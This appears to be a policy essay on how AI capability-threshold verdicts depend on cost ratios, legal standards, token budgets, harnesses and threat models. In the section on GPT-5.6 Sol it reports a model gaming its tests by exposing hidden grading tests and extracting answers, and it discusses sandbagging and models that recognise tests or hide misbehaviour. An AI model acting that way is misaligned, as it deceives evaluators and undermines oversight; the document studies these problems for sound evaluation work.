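Later writers have not settled the dispute. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make value judgments for deep-seated practical reasons. Stamenkovic (2023) argues in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'* that scientists should minimise, but not try to exclude, the influence of outside values on which claims they accept. A testing body could reduce that influence by publishing its borderline cases and the count under each way of grading them.

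### A formula for the cut-off

Someone who has a probability and a view of the two costs can combine them. Jeffrey uses the Bayes criterion, which is to choose the action with the greater expected value, or equivalently the smaller expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model has crossed. Treating it as crossed is a mistake only if it has not, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). Clearing it is a mistake only if it has crossed, so the expected cost is *p* × C(false clearance). Treating the model as crossed is the cheaper choice when

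*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(false clearance)].

The cost of each error is the extra loss compared with having made the right decision. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either in dollars or lives. If the errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and if a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 10%.

With 18 successes and every success rate equally likely beforehand (a "flat prior"), *p* is about 27%. The verdict is "not crossed" if the two errors are equally bad, but "crossed" if a false clearance is more than 0.73 / 0.27, or roughly 2.8, times as bad as a false alarm. Two officials who agreed on every fact about this model could therefore reach opposite verdicts if one thought a false clearance twice as bad as a false alarm and the other thought it four times as bad.

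| Cost of a false clearance relative to a false alarm | Cut-off probability | Fewest successes out of 40 that count as "crossed" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 21 |
| 3 times | 25% | 18 |
| 10 times | 9% | 16 |
| 100 times | 1% | 13 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 11 |

Raising the ratio from 3 to 1,000 lowers the required score only from 18 to 11, because the probability of crossing falls steeply as the score falls. People who disagree widely about the stakes will still agree on the verdict for a model that solves 5 tasks or one that solves 30. So when the result is clear and nobody doubts the test, the measurement view is nearly right in practice.

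The formula also shows how much worse a false clearance must be than a false alarm for a given rule to be best. With a flat prior, the rule that allows at most a 2.5% chance of false clearance (a cut-off between 13 and 14 successes) is best only for someone who thinks a false clearance is about 33 to 72 times as bad as a false alarm. A laboratory that adopts 2.5% because it is customary may never have considered whether it holds that view.

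The verdict also depends on how likely the testers thought it was, before the test, that the model was over the line. Suppose they put the chance at only 10%, perhaps because the model was a small update to a weak one. If they still treat all rates on the same side of the line as equally likely, 18 successes lower the probability to about 4%, and a verdict of "crossed" would be justified only if a false clearance were about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. If they started at 80%, the same score would leave the probability at 59%, enough for "crossed" even if the two errors were equally bad.

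Some statisticians hold that in many cases no starting probability is justified. For those cases Abraham Wald proposed the minimax criterion, which picks the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Applied to cut-off scores on the 40 tasks, minimax counts 18 successes as "crossed" once a false clearance is about 2.5 times as bad as the opposite error, close to the earlier figure of 2.8. Jeffrey considered minimax too pessimistic as a general policy, though he accepted that some situations call for maximum caution. Minimax needs no starting probability, but it still requires a loss for each of the two errors.

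### What the formula leaves out

The 27% holds only if the test measures the right thing and brings out all that the model can do. For example, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) points out that giving a model flawed code and asking for an attack tests whether it can exploit flaws, not whether it can do novel vulnerability research.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a one-in-five chance that her tools brought out much less than the model can do, and that if they did, the probability that it crossed the threshold is 60% whatever its score. For a model with 18 successes, the overall probability rises from 27% to about 33%, and the verdict changes once a false clearance is considered twice as bad as a false alarm. The effect is much larger for low scores. With 8 successes, the flat prior alone gives a probability of about 1 in 18,000, but doubt about the test raises it to 12%. Someone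 who thought a false clearance ten times as bad as a false alarm would have to treat this model as having crossed the threshold.

Nobody can calculate that one-in-five chance from the test results. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scores the ways a benchmark can fail by severity and likelihood, and assessors assign the likelihoods from available evidence, expert judgment and professional experience. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes combining test results with other evidence about attackers and harms in Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Such a network makes the assumptions visible and easier to update, but people still have to supply many of them.

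Doubt can also lower the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a non-expert make a weapon. A failed test is good evidence of safety only if testers elicited the model's abilities well, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that policymakers treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations can be too conservative, which burdens companies unnecessarily and risks "crying wolf". If repeated false alarms make people ignore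 a later, correct warning, that loss belongs in C(false alarm).

The cost of a false clearance is harder to estimate. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out that analysts cannot assign a probability or a loss to a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and damage of each. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, the federal government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The method would give estimates of C(false clearance) a firmer basis, but it cannot cover harms that the scenario writers fail to think of.

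The formula also treats a model barely over the threshold like one far beyond it, and it allows no third choice, such as further tests or release to a small group. It adds together losses that fall on different people. A developer bears much of the loss from a false alarm through lost sales, while the public bears most of the harm from a false clearance. If each counted only its own losses, they would use different cut-offs for the same model.

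### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Regulators of radiation and chemicals met these problems long before anyone tested AI models. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but science cannot answer. Standard-setting bodies had accepted a yearly radiation dose of about 170 millirems for the public. If the effect of radiation is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Weinberg reported that confirming this directly would take about 8 billion mice at the 95% confidence level and 195 million at 60%.

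His second example is closer to the problem of AI misuse. Engineers combined the failure rates of individual components to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at perhaps one in ten million per reactor per year. They could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail, and they could not check the estimate by running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

Weinberg recommended a different procedure for each kind of question. Scientists should first settle what they can by their usual methods. The trans-scientific questions that remain should go to a formal hearing, where opposing experts face cross-examination before a board, as in the licensing of US reactors. Politicians should decide whether a technology's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He thus treated the chance of an accident as a factual question, but one to be examined in a hearing rather than a laboratory.

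A letter in reply, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, suggested separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for AI thresholds because better trials might show how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, but no experiment could directly establish how often its release would lead to an attack.

### Separating assessment from management

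When officials can revise the facts to suit a policy, the public cannot tell whether the facts or the policy changed. Mayo (1988), in *Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk*, describes how EPA staff had prepared a recommendation on formaldehyde by the time the Reagan administration took office. Instead of signing it, new officials reassessed the evidence. They removed the highest risk estimates and gave less weight to rat studies that had found cancer and more to human studies that had not.

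*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, advised agencies to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management, though it did not recommend moving assessment into separate organisations. Risk assessment meant identifying a hazard, relating dose to response, estimating people's exposure, and describing the resulting risk. Risk management meant deciding what to do in light of costs, law and politics. The Council treated assessment as mainly factual, but recognised that where the evidence runs out, assessors have to choose among plausible assumptions, such as which curve to use when extending results from high doses to low ones. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write guidelines for them in advance.

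The Council later loosened the separation. *Understanding Risk* (1996) recommended that analysts and affected groups deliberate together throughout the process, including about which questions to study. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the conceptual distinction but asked decision-makers to set out their options before an assessment begins, so that assessors study what the choice depends on. An AI testing body that followed the later advice would ask which safeguards were under consideration before designing its tests. It would also publish its default assumptions, such as how skilled the attacker is, so that outsiders could see any changes to them.

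### Danger in court

American courts have had to decide how much proof of danger an agency needs. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. People also take in lead from food and old paint, and the EPA had concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify the precise amount of airborne lead that endangers health. Manufacturers argued that the law required proof of actual harm. A panel at first agreed and struck the rules down, as ELR's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975) records.

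The full D.C. Circuit reversed that result by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). It held that to endanger means something less than to harm, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. The EPA could therefore act on "a significant risk of harm". The judges treated the toxicity of lead, its absorption from the air and the share that came from cars as matters of fact, and asked whether the evidence gave the agency's conclusion a rational basis. They treated how much risk amounts to danger as partly a policy judgment, which the statute had given to the EPA's Administrator. Judge Wright's opinion added that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. The same relation appears in the cost formula, where a higher cost of false clearance lowers the probability needed for action.

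Four years later the Supreme Court demanded more from another agency, under a different statute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe, and to set the lowest feasible limit. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case, the Court set the limit aside. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk. For example, he wrote, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from gasoline vapour significant.

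Stevens treated the size of the risk as a factual matter that OSHA had to support with substantial evidence, though it could use cautious assumptions and did not need scientific certainty. He considered the size at which a risk becomes significant to be largely a policy question. Under his reading, an agency could not act merely because it could not show that a lower exposure was safe. Unless it also estimated the risk, a regulator with a similar statute might therefore have trouble defending a finding that an AI model's dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out. Justice Marshall, dissenting with three others, objected that requiring an estimate before scientists can produce one makes workers bear the burden of the uncertainty.

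The Court was more deferential in *Baltimore Gas and Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that the permanent storage of nuclear waste would release no radioactivity that affected the environment. The Commission admitted that this was uncertain, but it had deliberately overestimated other releases. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that judges should generally be most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, as opposed to simple findings of fact. The Court treated the prediction as a scientific determination for the Commission to make, and the decision to settle the matter once for all reactors, rather than in each licence hearing, as a procedural choice within the Commission's authority.

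In deciding whether to uphold the Commission's prediction, judges asked whether it had considered the relevant evidence, disclosed the uncertainty and explained its conclusion. They did not have to agree with the prediction. Their deference also depended on Congress having given the Commission the task of licensing reactors. A developer that clears its own model under its own policy does not gain that kind of authority by having comparable expertise.

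## How much the result depends on the tester

A court reviewing an agency, or an official applying a cost formula, starts from a finding of fact, such as 18 successes out of 40. Another team testing the same model might have reported 10 or 30 because it gave the model more computing time, different software or more attempts. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some of these choices changed the result greatly, while others had no detectable effect.

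### The computing budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published experiments on computing budgets for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Agents read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and testers normally stop them after a set number. AISI raised this limit in stages and recorded how many tasks the agents had solved at each stage.

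AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. AISI also estimated time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

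If a developer had set a threshold at eight hours, these models would fall well below it with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. No guard band for sampling error would cover a sevenfold difference.

A low token limit understates a model's ability most on long tasks. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled human would need. A task that takes a person ten times as long requires roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a run that was cut off looks the same in the results as one that failed. In one simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

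AISI found that AI models kept improving at simulated cyberattacks as testers let them use more tokens. It ran seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off. An attacker can buy this improvement without any extra skill. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, a 100-million-token run would cost $200.

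More computing does not raise scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works. If that is right, budgets may matter less for tests of biological knowledge, where the model usually gets no such feedback. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a score may also level off because the test's rules keep the model from using a larger budget.

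Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones. AISI's trend line for frontier models over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A laboratory that kept its token budget constant to compare models fairly would therefore underestimate the newest models the most.

### Repeated attempts

A tester can spend the same tokens on one long run or on several short ones. The earlier calculation, in which ten attempts raised a success rate from 20% to 89%, assumed that the model had the same chance on every task, but a model's chances vary between real tasks. METR runs each task six times when it estimates time horizons for software work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third,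 and had mixed results on the rest.

Extra attempts would clearly help only with the third of tasks that had mixed results. They would raise the share of tasks solved at least once from about half to about two-thirds, a much smaller gain than in that calculation. The true limit could be higher, because a model that fails a task six times may still be able to solve it. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, it would fail all six attempts 53% of the time.

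How many tries a tester should allow also depends on how much time an attacker loses when an attempt fails. Someone looking for a software flaw on his own computer can discard 99 failed exploits and use the hundredth. Someone growing a virus may not learn for weeks that some of the model's advice was wrong, and would then have to find out which part.

### Agent software and fine-tuning

An agent's scaffold, or harness, controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) compared the gains from tools, prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning with those from more training. The results suggested that most of the techniques reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training,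 so a tester who leaves it out may miss capabilities that an attacker with a copy of the model could afford to add.

More recent evidence on scaffolds is mixed. Sceptics of METR's estimates had suspected that commercial coding software would get better results than METR's own much simpler scaffolds. In February, METR (2026) compared the two kinds on its standard tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where several copies of a model propose actions and others rate them.

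METR found no statistically significant difference between the scaffolds Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the model's estimated time horizon.

This is good evidence that competent testers can sometimes use different software and get similar results. But it covers only two models, and METR thought that small changes to how it ran the commercial software might have improved performance moderately. While checking for faults, METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so it rescored those runs. A laboratory that had not read the transcripts would have reported a lower figure.

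Nobody has yet shown which features of a scaffold account for most of its effect. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to estimate how much scaffolds contribute using results from a public leaderboard, but their data were not detailed enough to separate the effects of individual components.

### Two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra

On another test, ARC-AGI-3, the harness made a large difference. The test consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026 on its leaderboard, *Results*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that score only with a special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain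 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize published a fuller comparison for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. The scores below, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are for different reasoning-effort settings.

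| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affected the score with the provider adapter, but with the standard harness the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. More reasoning did not reliably help, since the model did better with none than with a little. Extra spending does not explain the gap between the harnesses, because the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

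OpenAI had already found the likely cause while testing an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness at that time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

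ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. Identical conditions make sense for comparing models. But a capability threshold concerns what people can get a model to do, and the standard score was too low for that purpose because OpenAI's customers use the model with its memory features turned on. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as measuring different things.

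The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely shared comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and its predecessor's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, which was used for the 7.8%, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from changing the harness.

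### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced an even wider range, and this time every figure came from the same laboratory and the same runs. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

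METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon under three rules for scoring these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a logistic curve to success rates, which fall as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%. In an invented example, a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. A logistic curve through those two points, with time on a logarithmic scale, passes 50% at about 13 hours. If the tester reclassifies some cheating attempts as successes, so that the model solves 75% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve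 passes 50% at 256 hours. A change of 30 percentage points on the longest tasks has multiplied the time horizon by about 20, to a length far beyond that of any task in the test.

Discarding the attempts did not avoid the problem, because it left METR with no data for several of its long tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model.

METR's usual rule is sensible for many purposes, since a model that steals the answer to a research problem has not shown that it can do research. But Sol may have cheated on some tasks that it could have solved honestly. The right way to score a cheating attempt also depends on what the threshold is about, because the theft itself could be evidence of ability if the threshold concerned hacking. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might have had fewer such attempts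 to classify.

The 11.3-hour figure put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR did not regard any of its three figures as robust, but it still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

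Anyone who applied METR's fixed rule to these runs would have got 11.3 hours, but METR's testers decided that the result was too unreliable to use. That decision was probably right, and it required the kind of expert judgment metrologists use when an instrument behaves oddly. But it also means that METR's verdict on the threshold did not come from its protocol.

### Tests without enough hard tasks

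Even an honest model is hard to measure once it can do nearly everything in the test. If it solves all ten of the longest tasks, the tester can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is above 74%, but she learns almost nothing about tasks twice as long.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used for Sol. Its estimates for weaker models already had wide uncertainty. METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long a human would need for them instead of timing someone (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

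AISI had the same problem measuring hacking ability. The longest of its narrow tasks takes a human 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest ones, even with a budget of only 2.5 million tokens. AISI therefore could not tell from these tasks how quickly the models' reliability would fall on longer ones. Its estimate of 14 hours for frontier models with larger budgets exceeds the longest task, so it is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks.

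A test at its limit can still support some verdicts. If a threshold is set at four hours and a model reliably completes 12-hour tasks, the model has crossed it, even if nobody knows by how much. But the same results could not show that the model was below a 40-hour threshold. As models improve, more tests reach their limit, and developers find it harder to show that a model has not crossed the next threshold.

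Laboratories can write harder tasks. In November 2026, for example, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. METR also tried more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

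Open-ended tasks are closer to the work that a threshold for automated AI research covers, but they have no answer key. People have to grade the work, so the result depends partly on which graders the laboratory chooses. A laboratory that switches to more realistic tests to escape the limits of the old ones may get results that are harder to reproduce.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It could follow rules more carefully than it would elsewhere, or fail on purpose to avoid the consequences of a high score. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging.

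Extra trials do not correct this kind of error. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but deliberately fails half of those it could solve. It will score about 30%, and testing it on 4,000 tasks instead of 40 will make the testers more confident in that score, even though it is half the true figure. An ill-suited harness has the same effect, as with Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, but a model that fails deliberately, unlike a harness, can adapt to testers' attempts to find the problem.

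METR saw Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. By contrast, when METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, the model often ended by offering further help to a nonexistent user, apparently unaware that it was in an automated test.

Testers can look for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, remove clues that the model is being tested, or fine-tune the model on correct solutions to see whether its score jumps. A jump would show that the earlier score was too low. If the score doesn't jump, that is weaker evidence that the earlier score was accurate, because the fine-tuning might not have worked.

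METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release cannot show whether such a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out. Finding little misbehaviour may therefore reassure testers less as models become more capable.

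### Comparisons between laboratories

Chemists measure how much laboratories' results differ by sending each laboratory part of the same sample. The nearest equivalent for AI is a series of joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it made up answers about a text it had been given. A later exercise, in 2025, tested agents, including on hacking tasks. The institutes wanted to learn how details of method affect results, more than to rate the models, so the exercises provide little evidence about whether the institutes would agree on a threshold for dangerous capabilities.

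Outside reanalyses of METR's data show how much the result can vary when the runs are the same and only the analysis changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human attempts used to set the scale, since people take different amounts of time to complete a task and some fail. Taking the failed attempts into account raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed had been faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 12 hours could then have been about 5 hours or about 28.

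The rate of progress was much more stable, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models equally cancels out when an analyst compares models with each other, but not when she compares one model with a fixed threshold. METR's data are therefore better for measuring how fast AI is improving than for determining whether a particular model has passed a horizon of, say, eight hours.

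A tenfold increase in time horizon also represents a larger gain in capability in some parts of the scale than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer that set a warning level at a tenth of the real threshold would therefore get much less warning if the threshold were 30 minutes than if it were 5 hours.

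### What a fixed protocol can settle

Much of the disagreement in these cases comes from differences in procedure. On the measurement view, laboratories can remove that disagreement by agreeing on a harness, a budget, a number of attempts and a rule for handling cheating, as engineers agreed on a procedure for Rockwell hardness. Sol's three time horizons are consistent with this view, because each follows from a rule that METR stated. METR got similar results with its own scaffolds and the commercial ones, which suggests that some details would not need to be standardized.

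But the agreed figure would describe a model's performance under the protocol, which attackers do not have to follow. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a protocol with a fixed budget would understate their abilities by more with each generation. Laboratories could keep reproducing one another's results while false clearances became more common. Raising the budget would reduce false clearances but make new results hard to compare with old ones.

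The measurement view is stronger where results level off as testers spend more. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving. If they have, testers do not need to decide how much an attacker could spend, because spending more would not help. HealthBench scores level off, but results on AISI's simulated network attacks do not. Even when results level off, they do so only for the tools that the testers tried, and Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that two settings can hide much of what a model can do.

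For hacking, someone therefore has to choose a point on a rising curve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* and AISI both recommend publishing the whole curve instead of a single score. This resembles Jeffrey's advice to report a probability and leave the decision to others. On that curve, frontier models would cross an eight-hour threshold somewhere between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. A foreign intelligence service and a teenager with a stolen credit card would be at different points on it, and testers cannot learn from the curve which of them the threshold is meant to guard against.

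The price of computing also matters because, as AISI points out, more people can afford large token budgets as tokens become cheaper. Suppose a laboratory clears a model because crossing the threshold would take $10,000 of computing per attack, and the laboratory assumes attackers have only $1,000. If prices fall tenfold, the clearance is wrong, even though the model hasn't changed and the original test contained no error.

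## How a test score becomes a claim about danger

Suppose every laboratory agreed that a model solves 60% of a set of virology problems. Nobody could tell from that figure alone whether releasing the model would put anyone in danger. Getting from the score to the harm takes a threat model, which contains assumptions about at least six things:

- who the attacker is, for example a lone graduate, a criminal gang or a state
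- how skilled the attacker is, since advice that gets a beginner through a procedure may be useless to someone who has done it for years
- which tools the attacker would have had anyway
- which step of the attack is the bottleneck, because help with an easy step hardly changes the outcome
- how many people would try
- how defenders respond, from police who catch plotters to software companies that repair flaws

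### From ten percentage points to a yearly risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts numbers on these assumptions for one scenario, in which a lone attacker makes a known virus and starts an epidemic. The calculation multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory, how many of those the authorities or other obstacles would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would then die. Righetti compares today's risk with the risk in a hypothetical case where a randomised trial has shown that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points, and where AI also helps with planning the attack.

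| Quantity | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Science graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Capable graduates who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| People of all types able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (90% interval) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

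The trial would supply only the first row. Righetti assumed the second, reasoning that more people would try if they knew that AI made success more likely. Without that assumption, the same central figures give a yearly risk of about 0.6% instead of 1.05%. No laboratory experiment could show whether the assumption is right. The intervals are so wide that the low end with AI help equals the central estimate without it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6% with AI help.

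Another group of forecasters expected uplift to matter less. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters imagined a trial in which 25% of novices completed the core laboratory tasks with AI and 5% without it. Fivefold uplift thus only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk, so a developer's report of 5× uplift does not imply five times the danger. One likely reason the risk rose less than the uplift is that the question also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices' skill.

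### A two-day planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Scores averaged 25% ± 13% in the control group, 42% ± 11% in the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% ± 13% in the group with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4.

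Anthropic compared these ratios with two limits from its own threat analysis. Uplift of 5× or more, or a gain of at least 0.8 in the raw score, would create significant additional risk. Uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's result was below 2.8×, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In effect, Anthropic applied a guard band, a safety margin below the limit, without stating how wide it was.

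Some margin was necessary because a ratio is very sensitive to its denominator. If the ± 13 points describe the uncertainty in each group's average, the control group's true average could be 12% or 38%. Dividing 63% by these gives an uplift of 5.3× or 1.7×, a range that includes both of Anthropic's limits. If the 13 points instead describe how much individual participants differed, the average of nine people has a standard error of about 4 points. Moving the control score up or down by that much gives an uplift between about 2.2× and 3.0×, a range that includes 2.8×.

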